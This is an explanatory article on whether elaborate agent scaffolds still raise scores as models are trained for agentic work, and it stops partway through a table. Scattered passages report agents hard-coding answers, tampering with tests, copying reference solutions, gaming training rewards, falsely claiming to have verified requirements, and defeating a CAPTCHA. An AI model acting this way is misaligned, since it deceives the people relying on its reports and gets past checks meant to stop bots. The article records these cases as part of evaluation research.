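# Whether scaffolding gains shrink as AI models are trained to act as agents

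## What a scaffold does for a model

A scaffold is the software around a language model that turns the model's text into actions. It runs the commands that the model writes, opens files, returns the results and repeats this until the work ends. Many writers call it a harness, which means nearly the same thing. Scaffolds for the models of 2023 and 2024 often prescribed how the model should plan, divide a task or check its work, which could raise scores a great deal. Developers have since trained models directly on this sort of work, and researchers disagree about how much an elaborate scaffold still adds.

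The model itself takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words encoded as integers, and produces more tokens one at a time. Its weights, which are billions of numbers, determine how likely each possible next token is. The weights normally stay fixed after training, and the only information the model has from earlier calls is what the next prompt contains. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call, counting both input and output.

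In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. All later training is called post-training. One post-training method, supervised fine-tuning, adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to reproduce example responses. For agent work, an example can be the whole transcript of a task that someone finished with tools. In another method, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. An attempt at a software task has to run inside some scaffold. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) point out in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that developers post-train models with particular scaffolds, so the boundary between model and scaffold is not always sharp.

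A tool call is text that a model outputs in an agreed format, naming a tool and the arguments for it. For example, a call might name the shell tool and give a command that lists a directory. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), separates proposing an action from executing it, because something outside the model has to check the call, run it and report what happened.

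### One repair, step by step

*How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, uses the request "fix the failing tests" as its example. Suppose the tests are for a small program that exports customer records to a spreadsheet, and one fails.

Before the model produces anything, the scaffold builds a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does this. The prompt starts with general instructions and tool definitions, followed by notes on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, then the current directory and shell type, and finally the user's request.

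The model first outputs a tool call, which is a request to run the test suite. The scaffold checks the call against its permission rules and runs the tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses a command can reach. It then adds the tests' output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model, which has no other record of the earlier steps.

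The test output names the function that failed. The model's second call is a text search for that name, and the scaffold returns the matching lines. A third call opens the file. The function writes customer names without quotation marks, so a comma inside a name splits one column into two. The fourth call is an edit that gives the exact text to replace and its replacement.

Suppose the old text in the model's edit call has one space too many and matches nothing in the file. The scaffold built for *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) returns every tool error to the model as an ordinary result, rather than crashing as a careless scaffold would. The model can then issue the edit again with the right text, and the scaffold applies it. The scaffold also refuses an edit to any file that the model has not opened in the current session, and after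 each successful edit to a Python file it runs a quick syntax check and attaches the findings.

The prompt has grown at every step. Six steps would fit easily in a modern context window, but Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls on a single request and fill it. Codex therefore replaces the history with a shorter stand-in once the token count passes a threshold. Fan and colleagues' scaffold trims in two stages. Past a first threshold, it replaces bulky old tool outputs with short stubs and keeps the originals in storage. Past a second, it has the model summarise the oldest events. The original request and the latest turns stay word for word. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that summarising may drop detailed instructions from early in a conversation.

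The model's next call runs the tests again, and this time they pass. The model then writes the user a short message with no tool call. In Codex, the lack of a tool call is the signal to stop and return control to the user. Other scaffolds have further stopping rules. For *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues read the source code of eleven coding scaffolds. One stops at a limit on cost or number of steps, and another has an optional mode in which a second model call judges the finished run and may send the agent back to work.

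The agent loop is the cycle of prompt, model output, executed action and returned result. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) counts it among the core elements every scaffold needs, since a model without a loop answers once and stops. The paper also counts context management as a core element, because every multi-step task accumulates output that competes for space in the context window.

A benchmark scores a system, which consists of a model, its scaffold, and settings such as the token budget or time limit. The code under repair is the environment that the model and scaffold act on, and is not part of either.

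### Strategy, access and error handling

Gertler and colleagues list eight parts of a scaffold, Barbaste and colleagues seven and Guo and colleagues six, and the lists overlap heavily. The lists are useful for describing and comparing products, but sorting the parts by what each one supplies is more useful for working out what training could take over.

| What the part supplies | Parts | Example from the repair |
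|---|---|---|
| Strategy: how to go about the task | Instructions on method, planning stages, review stages, parallel attempts, division of work among subagents | An order to write a plan before opening any file |
| Access: what the model can see and do | Tools, permissions, sandbox, project notes, memory from earlier sessions | The shell, the search tool, the list of writable folders |
| Error handling: what happens when a step fails | Error messages, retries, time limits, detection of repeated actions, trimming of an overfull history | The report that the edit matched nothing |

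Fan and colleagues' scaffold implements a strategy, planning, in software. An instruction explains how to keep a plan, a reminder on the first turn prompts the model to write one before acting, a dedicated tool stores it, and the scaffold adds the current plan to the model's input on every later turn. Without these components, the model may still plan in its own reasoning, so the researchers say their experiments measure the effect of this planning machinery, not of planning in general. That distinction is central to much of the dispute over scaffolds, because a model that plans unprompted has less need for software that makes it plan.

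However skilled a model is, it needs a scaffold to access files. The scaffold can offer separate tools for reading, editing, listing and searching, or only bash, the common command-line shell, through which a competent model can do all of these. Permissions and the sandbox limit this access. Gertler and colleagues distinguish the two because they fail separately. A process can stay inside its sandbox and still delete work that nobody authorised it to touch, and an approval rule does not help once a process has escaped the sandbox.

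Small design choices in error handling matter. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared scaffolds in matched runs and found that OpenHands, an open-source agent platform, ends a run after the model repeats an identical failing action. Pi, a much smaller scaffold, has no default time limit on shell commands, so a command that hangs returns nothing and the model gets no sign that anything is wrong. Fan and colleagues' scaffold responds to repetition more mildly than OpenHands does. When it detects a streak of identical calls, it inserts a single reminder to change course.

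Some parts of a scaffold fit more than one category. Context management supplies access when it selects which notes and files the model receives, and it handles errors when it trims a history that would otherwise overflow and end the run. A dedicated editing tool gives access, and its built-in checks catch mistakes. Review can be error handling, as when a syntax check reports an undefined name, but a required stage in which a second model call criticises the work is strategy, because it prescribes when and how checking happens.

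### From minimal to elaborate scaffolds

A minimal scaffold is a simple loop with one or a few general tools and no prescribed strategy. An elaborate scaffold prescribes strategy through planners, reviewers, parallel attempts, fixed stages or tools for one type of task. Most products fall between the two, and revisions can make a product more minimal or more elaborate.

ReAct (2022) is one of the simplest scaffolds, in which the model reasons, takes an action, reads the result and repeats. Nearly every later scaffold contains some version of this loop.

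mini-SWE-agent is close to a bare implementation of the same idea. Its makers, from the Princeton and Stanford team behind the SWE-bench benchmark, describe it on PyPI's *mini-swe-agent* page (PyPI is the public index of Python packages) as some 100 lines of code for the agent itself, with bash as the only tool. Each command runs as an independent process, and the history is one growing list of messages that the scaffold never trims.

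Zechner (2025) built Pi, a coding agent with a small scaffold, and describes it in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*. Pi has four default tools (read, write, edit and bash), a system prompt of about twenty lines, and a loop with no step limit that runs until the model responds without a tool call. The prompt includes brief advice on method, such as reading a file before editing it, so even Pi gives the model some strategy.

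Codex and Claude Code are native scaffolds, meaning that a model's developer ships them with the model. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has compared several native scaffolds on its own tasks. It describes Codex as a simple loop much like ReAct, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. The main agent in Claude Code is also a simple loop, but it can start subagents, which are separate model sessions with their own context windows, to search code or plan the next steps. Both come with far longer instructions than METR's own scaffolds, including advice to keep to-do lists on long tasks. Codex has changed since METR described it, and by July 2026 it could also hand work to subagents.

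OpenHands is in the same middle region but, unlike the native scaffolds, works with models from many developers. It records every event of a run in a persistent log, can execute several tool calls in parallel, and checks for five patterns of an agent being stuck in a loop.

Triframe, one of METR's two default scaffolds, is at the elaborate end of the range. Before every action, however trivial, it has an advisor subagent propose a strategy, several actor subagents each propose possible actions, and several rater subagents compare the proposals. It then executes only the highest-rated action.

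A scaffold can have a lot of code and still leave nearly all the strategy to the model, so code length is a poor guide to where a scaffold belongs on this line. Barbaste and colleagues put Codex at about 1.1 million lines of code in July 2026, but most of the code in such products handles safety, the user interface and extensions.

### The benchmarks and the question

Four benchmarks recur in the debate. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software problems from GitHub, which human annotators checked for clear descriptions, correct tests and solvability. SWE-Bench Pro, from Scale AI, has the same form but harder problems, whose solutions tend to be longer and to span several files. Terminal-Bench gives a system a command line and a complete job to finish there. Its task sets differ enough between versions that scores from version 2.1 and version 4 are not interchangeable. ARC-AGI-3, from the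 ARC Prize Foundation, places a system in small unfamiliar games without stating the rules or the goal, which it has to discover by acting.

SWE-bench treats scaffolds in two ways. Its full leaderboard accepts any system, from plain loops to ones that make several attempts and review them. Its "bash only" setting runs every model under mini-SWE-agent, so that differences in score reflect the models as far as possible. Even this scaffold can affect scores. The maintainers caution that results from mini-SWE-agent's first and second major releases are not necessarily comparable, partly because the first extracted commands from the model's plain text and the second uses the tool-call format.

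The advantage of an elaborate scaffold over a minimal one may shrink as developers train models to use tools, correct their own errors and persist through long tasks. In 2024, the makers of mini-SWE-agent built an earlier scaffold, SWE-agent, with special tools and interfaces that they then considered important. A year later they wrote on PyPI that more capable models had made much of this unnecessary. However, Li and colleagues tested models released in 2026, all trained for agent work, and found that a model that does well in one scaffold can still do much worse in another.

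## What it would mean for a scaffolding gain to shrink

The findings of SWE-agent and of Li and colleagues can both be right, because they come from different comparisons. SWE-agent compared a scaffold with special tools to a bare loop, while Li and colleagues compared several working scaffolds with one another. Some of the largest claims for scaffolding rest on a third comparison, between a model with a scaffold and the same model without one.

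### Gain over nothing, gain over a simple loop, and spread

The gain over no scaffold is a system's score minus the score of the same model answering in a single reply, without tools. When the task is to change files in a repository, the model alone scores about zero, so this gain is nearly the system's whole score. The scaffolding gain is how much better a model does under an elaborate scaffold than under a minimal one on the same tasks. The scaffold spread is the difference between one model's best and worst scores across a set of scaffolds.

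The scores in this table are invented.

| Scaffold | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| A product that suits neither model | 15% | 60% |
| Minimal | 20% | 80% |
| Elaborate | 40% | 88% |

From the older model to the newer one, the elaborate scaffold's gain over no scaffold grows from 40 points to 88, while the scaffolding gain, which is its lead over the minimal scaffold, falls from 20 points to 8. The scaffold spread, leaving out the first row, goes from 25 points to 28, so a company choosing a product for the newer model can still lose a lot by choosing badly.

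Different measures of the scaffolding gain can also move in opposite directions in real scores. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) matched entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard that use the same model. With OpenHands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 66.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude 4 Sonnet solved 70.4%, so the gain over no scaffold rose by about 4 points. From the older model to the newer one, OpenHands' lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 13.6 points to 5.5.

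The measured gain therefore depends heavily on the baseline. In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared scaffolds with the general-purpose scaffold from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). They point out that many of these scaffolds would look far better against a baseline without tool calls.

The spread depends on which scaffolds a researcher includes, and adding one can widen it but never narrow it. *ShellBench* (2026) avoids this problem by testing eleven models in five scaffolds and measuring how far each scaffold typically moves a model from that model's own average. The typical shift was 1.4 points for OpenClaw and 4.7 for Claude Code.

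### Points, odds and failures removed

Whether a gain has shrunk also depends on the unit used to measure it. These are the invented scores for the minimal and elaborate scaffolds again, in three units.

| Measure | Older model (20% to 40%) | Newer model (80% to 88%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in points | 20 | 8 |
| Odds ratio | 2.67 | 1.83 |
| Share of failures removed | 25% | 40% |

Odds are successes divided by failures. With the elaborate scaffold, the older model's odds rise from 20/80 (0.25) to 40/60 (0.67), a ratio of 2.67. The newer model's odds rise from 80/20 (4) to 88/12 (7.33), a ratio of 1.83. The scaffold cuts the older model's failures per 100 tasks from 80 to 60, a reduction of one quarter, and the newer model's from 20 to 12, a reduction of two fifths.

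So the gain has shrunk in points and in odds but grown as a share of failures removed. Points are useful to someone who wants to know how many more tasks a system will finish. The share of failures removed is useful to a firm that pays people to fix the agent's mistakes, since the elaborate scaffold now saves 40% of that work.

Odds are useful for comparing models with very different scores, because the same change in odds moves a score by fewer points near 0% and 100%. If the elaborate scaffold had kept its odds ratio of 2.67, it would have raised the newer model's score from 80% to about 91%, a gain of 11 points. By this measure, the scale accounts for about 9 of the 12 points by which the gain fell, and a weaker scaffold effect accounts for the other 3. Gundlach and colleagues convert scores to log odds because, they argue, a step from 94% to 95% often reflects a larger gain in capability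 than a one-point step near the middle of the scale.

Comparing gains by odds ratio is still a modelling choice, and some scaffold parts do not multiply the odds of success. A checker that caught and repaired one failure in four with either model would raise the older model's success rate from 20% to 40% and the newer one's from 80% to 85%. The odds ratio would drop from 2.67 to 1.42, although the checker worked equally well for both.

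The same conversion works for the leaderboard entries that Hu and colleagues matched. OpenHands removed 29% of the failures that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had under mini-SWE-agent and 16% of those that Claude 4 Sonnet had, so its advantage shrank on every measure. For another scaffold, listed as "Tools", the gain fell from 10.4 points to 7.5 between the same two models, but the share of failures removed barely changed, from 22% to 21%.

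### Ceilings and time horizons

A ceiling effect arises when scores are so close to the maximum that further differences can't show up. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code solves all but four of their 642 tasks (99.4%), so a better scaffold could add at most 0.6 points. Their eleven systems score between 87.2% and 99.4% on the full set, but between 52.9% and 98.0% on a split of 51 hard tasks. Differences are easier to see on the harder tasks, though scores from only 51 tasks are noisy.

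The highest achievable score may also be below 100%. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in the original SWE-Bench Pro. In 141 of those, the main defect was that the hidden tests required behaviour the instructions never mentioned, so a sensible solution could fail. Suppose 10 of the 100 tasks in the invented example were impossible for this reason. The newer model would then have only 10 fixable failures under the minimal scaffold, and the elaborate scaffold would remove 8 of them, which is 80% rather than 40%.

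A scaffolding gain can vanish without a ceiling effect. Hu and colleagues also ran mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent with many more components, on 300 tasks from the original SWE-Bench Pro. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the two scored 33.7% and 34.3%. Each left about two thirds of the tasks unsolved, so a ceiling effect is unlikely to explain the tie.

A time horizon avoids some of these problems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR estimates it by running a system on tasks of many lengths, fitting a curve of success against length, and finding the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Because the success rate is fixed, a better model gets a longer time horizon instead of a score closer to 100%. The method requires some tasks long enough for the system to fail, and a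 sound estimate of how long each task would take a person.

Whether the gain shrinks also depends on the unit. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an elaborate scaffold lengthens an older model's horizon from one hour to two and a newer model's from eight hours to twelve. The gain has grown from one hour to four, but as a multiple it has fallen from 2 to 1.5. Multiples are the more natural unit if horizons grow by multiples.

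### Why cost belongs beside the score

An elaborate scaffold can raise a model's score by using more computation, or it can reach the same score with less. In the DeepSeek-V4-Pro comparison, the more elaborate scaffold, OpenCode, no longer improved the score, but it used about 1.18 million prompt tokens per task, over a third fewer than mini-SWE-agent's roughly 1.86 million. With Qwen3.7-Max, OpenCode led by 2.7 points but used about twice as many prompt tokens.

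Gundlach and colleagues found cases on HAL in which a specialist scaffold matched the general one's accuracy at roughly a hundredth of the price. They estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so the largest savings equal about two years of progress in models. They also found that some scaffolds raised accuracy only by using many more tokens. Token counts don't track price exactly, because providers usually charge less for cached input, which they can reuse from an earlier call. In Li and colleagues' runs, one scaffold took 94 to 99% of its input from the cache, and the others took 49 to 77%.

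### A fair comparison over time

Public leaderboards seldom contain the right comparison. Guo and colleagues list GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified at 23.2% under SWE-agent, 38.4% under AutoCodeRover-v2 and 38.8% under Agentless. They list the newer Gemini 3 Pro at 74.2% under mini-SWE-agent and 76.2% under its vendor's scaffold. The gaps of 15.6 and 2 points don't show that the scaffold's effect shrank, because the first is the spread among three research scaffolds, the second is the vendor scaffold's lead over a minimal loop, and no scaffold is listed for both models.

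A test of shrinkage needs at least the older and the newer model, each run with both the minimal and the elaborate scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls such a two-by-two grid the smallest valid design. It proposes holding the task order, execution environment, grading script, model settings and stopping rules constant across the grid.

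The tasks must be the same in all four cells, and the type of task can determine whether the gain shrinks. Hu and colleagues found that OpenCode's lead narrowed on issue repair as models improved, but on ProgramBench, where the task is to write a whole program from scratch, only the newest models could consistently make use of OpenCode. A newer model may also have seen the solutions to old public tasks in training, which would raise its score under the minimal scaffold and make the scaffolding gain look smaller than it is. Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub during testing on 351 tasks that it had "solved". When they blocked the site, it still solved only 237 of them. Such copying would inflate the score of a scaffold with a good web tool.

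A fair comparison gives each scaffold the same budget in tokens, or better, in money. Hu and colleagues instead gave OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent 250 steps each per task. With Qwen3.7-Max, OpenCode averaged 72 tool calls in 37 steps and mini-SWE-agent averaged 42 in 44 steps, so one OpenCode step did more work. The problem is worse for scaffolds that make several attempts and choose among them. Any system improves if it can try repeatedly and count its best attempt, as the pass@k measure does, so the minimal scaffold should get the same number of tokens to use for its own attempts. The budget should also include any extra model calls a scaffold makes, such as those that summarise a long history.

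Each cell also needs repeated runs, and more tasks than most studies have. For *n* yes-or-no tasks and a success rate *p*, the standard error of a single score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Li and colleagues' Terminal-Bench 4 set has 63 tasks, so a score near 50% has a standard error of √(0.25/63), or about 6 points. A shrinking gain is a difference between two differences, so its standard error combines the errors of four scores. If each score in the invented example came from a separate set of 63 tasks, the fall of 12 points would have a standard error of about 10 points. The fall would reach two standard errors with about 185 tasks per cell. Using the same tasks in every cell reduces both the standard error and the number of tasks needed, because the effect of a task that is hard for every system largely cancels out.

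Repeating the whole experiment reduces a different part of the noise, the random variation between runs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites an experiment with ten reruns of one model in one scaffold on SWE-bench Verified. The scores spread by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even with the model's sampling randomness switched off. The paper also notes that earlier scaffold comparisons of its kind ran each combination only once or twice. Some published narrowing is therefore weak evidence that scaffolding gains shrink. For example, OpenCode's lead with Qwen models on SWE-Bench Pro fell from 6.0 points to 2.7, a change of ten tasks out of 300.

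Noise makes the scaffold spread look larger than it is, because the best and worst scores are partly the luckiest and unluckiest. Five equally good scaffolds, each with an independent error of 6 points, would on average show a gap of about 15 points between best and worst. Testing the scaffolds on the same tasks reduces this gap, but by an unknown amount in Li and colleagues' study, which counted one run per task and did not measure run-to-run variation. Claude Opus 5's spread of 27 points on Terminal-Bench 4 is hard to explain by chance, but GPT-6 Astra's spread of 11 points could easily be chance.

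Finally, the elaborate scaffold should not have been tuned to the older model. Designers usually build such a scaffold by watching some model fail and adding a part for each failure. A newer model that behaves differently may gain less from it because the parts no longer fit, even if a scaffold built for the newer model would help it as much as the old scaffold helped the older model. Zhang and colleagues cite a case on Terminal-Bench in which a scaffold tuned around one model gave a lower score with another. One remedy is to spend equal effort tuning the scaffold to each model, on tasks outside the test. The comparison then measures whether building scaffolds still helps, rather than whether an old scaffold still helps. Gundlach and colleagues say that their data do not cover a long enough period to show how scaffolds have improved.

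### What a variance split reports

Many studies run a whole grid of models and scaffolds and report what share of the variation in scores each accounts for. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, define the split like this:

score = overall mean + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + run-to-run deviation

A model's effect is its average score over all scaffolds minus the overall mean, and a scaffold's effect is its average score over all models minus the overall mean. The interaction is how far a particular pair scores above or below the overall mean plus these two effects, so it measures scaffold fit. Each component's share of the variation is its sum of squares over the grid divided by the total sum of squares. A study that keeps the result for every task can add a share for the task, since some tasks are harder than others for every system.

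The split attributes 93% of the variance in the four invented scores (20, 40, 80 and 88) to the model, 6% to the scaffold and 1% to the interaction. Only the interaction reflects the shrinkage, because without it both models would gain the same number of points from the elaborate scaffold. A gain can therefore shrink by more than half while the interaction accounts for only 1% of the variance, if the models' scores are far enough apart.

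The shares also depend heavily on which models a researcher picks. If the researcher replaces the older model with another new one that scores 79% and 87%, the elaborate scaffold adds 8 points to each model. That is less than the average of 14 points in the first grid, but the scaffold's share of the variance rises from 6% to 98%, because the models barely differ in score.

The best-known figure of this kind comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested three models under three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice. Changing the scaffold produced 7.8 times as much variance as changing the model. They chose models that were close together on a coding leaderboard, and they limit their thesis to models of comparable strength and do not claim that the ratio is universal. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which pools results from many benchmarks,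 finds that the range across models is 5.2 times the range across scaffolds. The two results do not contradict each other. The Harbor figure compares average effects, so a scaffold that helps some models and hurts others can have an average effect near zero.

Wang and colleagues avoided some of this by running five open-weight models under five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, with three runs per combination and the same time limit. The scaffold and its interaction with the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variance. Wang and colleagues also prove that this interaction adds equally to the numerator and denominator of the kind of ratio Zhang and colleagues report, so whether the ratio is above or below 1 depends only on the model and scaffold effects. A large interaction pulls the ratio towards 1, so the ratio alone is not enough to tell how much the fit between model and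 scaffold matters.

A variance split can also show what further testing would achieve. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimate how reliably a benchmark ranks models, as opposed to systems:

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/*t* + V(model × scaffold)/*s* + V(rest)/(*t* × *s*)]

Here V is a variance, *t* the number of tasks and *s* the number of scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks every error term except the model-scaffold interaction, which shrinks only with more scaffolds. The nine HAL benchmarks in their analysis have two or three scaffolds each. Even infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1. They advise re-estimating reliability whenever the set of models changes.

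Hardy and colleagues fit their statistical model to individual task results on the log-odds scale, because simpler approximations are misleading when scores are near the minimum or maximum. From these results, they estimate an 84% probability that, across the nine benchmarks, the scaffold affects which tasks a system solves more than the AI model does. Systems with different scaffolds can therefore get the same total score, with a scaffolding gain of zero between them, while solving quite different tasks.

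## How training moves scaffold functions into the model

If scaffolding gains shrink from one generation of models to the next, the most likely cause is absorption, in which training makes a model do what a scaffold used to do for it. Suppose an elaborate scaffold tells the model to run the tests before it finishes. A newer model that runs the tests anyway gains nothing from the instruction, so its score under a minimal scaffold moves closer to its score under the elaborate one. Developers can cause absorption by fine-tuning a model on recorded runs or by reinforcement learning in live runs. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as the standard recipe.

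### Fine-tuning on recorded runs

For fine-tuning, a developer runs a capable model on many tasks in a scaffold, discards the bad transcripts and trains a model to reproduce the rest. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did the collecting and filtering on a small scale in *Polar*. They ran a large Qwen model in Pi on 1,638 software tasks from seven repositories. They kept a run only if the final code passed the tests that had failed before and broke none of the others. That left 504 runs, averaging 51 model turns each, which they published for others to train on.

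If a transcript shows an instruction to plan and then a plan, fine-tuning teaches the model to plan when instructed, and the scaffold still has to give the instruction. For the model to take over the scaffold's function, it needs transcripts that show the behaviour without the prompt for it. The KwaiKAT team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes one way to get them. On tasks that the model never solved, the team added "temporary scaffolding" in the form of hints about what to inspect or verify, without revealing the solution, and the pass rate rose to about 20%. The team then kept the working fix and generated a new transcript from the original task, without the hints. It added a transcript to the training data only if it passed verification, agreed with the fix and leaked nothing from the hints.

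Passing the tests is a poor filter on its own. The KwaiKAT team found that some successful runs hard-coded answers or tampered with the tests, so it also scores how the model explored, reasoned before editing, verified its work and recovered from errors. Li and colleagues describe a run that this kind of scoring would need to catch. In three scaffolds, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a check meant to keep bots out, and stopped to ask the user for help. Two of the scaffolds ended the run there, and it scored zero. The third, a coding agent the researchers assembled from the openJiuwen framework, automatically sent the model a message to continue, twice. The model then got past the CAPTCHA by transcribing its audio version and completed the task. A developer who kept only the highest-scoring runs would train the next model to defeat such checks.

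### Reinforcement learning in a live scaffold

Polar, software built by Xu and colleagues, runs reinforcement learning through unmodified scaffolds. Training software usually requires engineers to rewrite an agent's loop to fit the trainer. Polar instead places a proxy between the scaffold and the model. The scaffold works on a task as it would for a user, while the proxy forwards its calls to the model in training and records the exact tokens that come back, with their probabilities. When the run ends, Polar joins the calls into longer transcripts and marks the tokens that the model wrote. Tests then score the final code. Only the marked tokens count in training, so the model does not learn to imitate tool outputs or the scaffold's own messages.

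The researchers trained with GRPO (group-relative policy optimisation), which compares several attempts at the same task. In its simplest form, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, and a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in passing attempts more likely and those in failing attempts less likely. GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a passing attempt gets as much credit as the decisive edit. Over many tasks, the steps that occur more often in passing attempts become more likely.

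In this way a scaffold function can enter the weights without anyone describing it. If the scaffold has no testing stage, the model will run the tests in some attempts and skip them in others, and the attempts with tests should pass more often. If the scaffold runs the tests every time, attempts do not differ in whether they test, so GRPO has little to reinforce. By this reasoning, a model should learn more strategy from reinforcement learning under a minimal scaffold than under an elaborate one, although the experiments described below do not isolate that effect.

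Under GRPO, the model also learns nothing from a task on which every attempt fails, because every advantage is then zero. *Harness-S* (2026) gets past this by taking tasks that the model fails under a base scaffold, obtaining successes on them from "sibling" scaffolds with different repair strategies, and training the model to keep the ability under the base scaffold alone. The gains persisted under the base scaffold on three benchmarks, which is one of the most direct demonstrations of absorption. Like the KwaiKAT team's hints in fine-tuning, the sibling scaffolds help the model succeed once so that training has a success to learn from.

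Training reinforces any behavior that raises the reward, including cheating. DeepSeek-AI frequently saw agents try to game the reward during training, in some cases by getting leaked answers from package mirrors.

### Six functions, and how far training has taken them over

ReAct used worked examples in the prompt to make a model write out its reasoning before each action. Reasoning models now do this because of training, and DeepSeek-AI also trains how much they do it. A line in the system prompt gives an effort level *b* from 1 to 100, and reinforcement learning subtracts a penalty for long reasoning from the reward:

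penalty = min[*C*, *k*(*b*) × *ℓ*/*L*], where *k*(*b*) = *k*₀ exp(−(*b* − *b*min)/*τ*)

Here *ℓ* is the number of reasoning tokens, *L* a reference length and *C* a cap. Each time the effort level rises by *τ*, the penalty per token falls to about 37% of its previous value. The algorithm compares attempts only with others at the same level, so it never rewards a low-effort answer for being shorter than a high-effort one. Raising the level from 25 to 100 lifted the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 82.4% to 90.6% and used roughly 2.5 times as many output tokens. The scaffold no longer has to elicit the reasoning, but it or the user still sets the effort level.

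Tool calls once needed a lot of software support. The first major release of mini-SWE-agent extracted commands from plain text, and many scaffolds gave models long instructions on format. Training on tool use has made most calls well-formed, but the skill can be tied to particular tools. The KwaiKAT team therefore randomises tool names, argument conventions and output formats without changing what the tools do. Even recent models still make mistakes in tool calls. OpenHands ended 55 of the runs that Li and colleagues examined because the model kept repeating a failing action. In 48 of those runs, Kimi K3 kept reissuing an edit call without its required content. Kimi K3 avoided this error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

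The evidence on planning is less direct. Fan and colleagues' scaffold stores a plan and shows it to the model on every turn. The KwaiKAT team instead selects transcripts partly for good reasoning before the first edit, so that fine-tuning teaches the model to reason that way. DeepSeek-AI raised its model's scores on several coding benchmarks by extending reinforcement learning in the Minimal mode of its own scaffold, DeepSeek Harness. Those gains could as easily come from better edits as from better planning. A model can also come to depend on a fixed planning stage. The KwaiKAT team lists a single "control-flow pattern", the order in which a scaffold moves through its stages, among the things a model can overfit to.

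Reflexion (2023), an early scaffold method for checking and retrying, has the model write a comment on a failed attempt and read it before trying again. The KwaiKAT team trains models to recover from failures by planting faults in the environment: missing dependencies, commands that fail once, truncated outputs and noisy logs. Li and colleagues classified 192 responses to failure signals in ten pairs of Terminal-Bench 4 runs and found that the model had initiated 180 of them, which suggests that recent models start most repairs themselves. The most common response was to diagnose the problem or patch it, which resolved the failure in 116 of 133 cases.

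Models are much worse at judging whether the finished work meets the requirements. Kimi K3 failed 45 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks in openJiuwen, and in 35 of those it wrote in its closing report that it had verified every requirement. The scaffold prompts the model to check all requirements again, but this prompt did not decide the outcome of any pair of runs that Li and colleagues read. In one task, the model spent seven more turns rechecking a video output with the same faulty comparison it had built earlier. It again reported a perfect match, but the grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440. Li and colleagues suggest training on contrasting pairs of runs, one with a sound acceptance test and one without, though they have not tried this.

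Scaffolds used to do almost all the management of long contexts. Longer context windows have reduced the need for this, and much of that change comes from pre-training and model architecture. DeepSeek-AI trained on sequences of 64,000 tokens for most of pre-training, then extended them to a million. Allowing contexts of that length in reinforcement learning further improved results on very long tasks. The team also cut the memory the model needs per token of context to 890 bytes, about a quarter of its predecessor's figure, so a full window takes 0.89 gigabytes. Under openJiuwen, Kimi K3 filled enough of its window to trigger compression in only one of 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks. Yet for one security benchmark, DeepSeek-AI ran its model in Claude Code because of the way that scaffold compacts a session.

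Delegation to subagents differs from the other five functions because training makes the scaffold's support for it more useful instead of redundant. Triframe, METR's elaborate scaffold, fixes the roles of its subagents in advance. In the Agent Team mode of DeepSeek Harness, a lead agent decides when to start a teammate and what to give it, and the scaffold provides a mailbox, a shared task board, and a tool for starting teammates. DeepSeek-AI trained this behavior with a reward for finishing the task, a bonus for delegating and communicating, and a penalty based on the longest chain of steps that had to happen one after another. On 172 ProgramBench tasks with an eight-hour limit, 30.0% of the team's runs almost completely succeeded, against 20.4% for a single agent. These results are preliminary, and they compare the best team configurations with the best single-agent ones. Because the limit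 was on time, the team could also have used far more tokens than the single agent. The bonus is a further complication because it rewards delegation whether or not it helps.

### Learning the task or learning the tools

All of this training takes place inside some scaffold, and the model may learn that scaffold's conventions along with the task. Xu and colleagues' main experiment suggests how much of a gain can come from the conventions. They trained a separate copy of one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, in each of four scaffolds on the same 293 software tasks, using each task once. They then tested each copy on SWE-bench Verified in the scaffold where it had trained.

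| Scaffold | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 |
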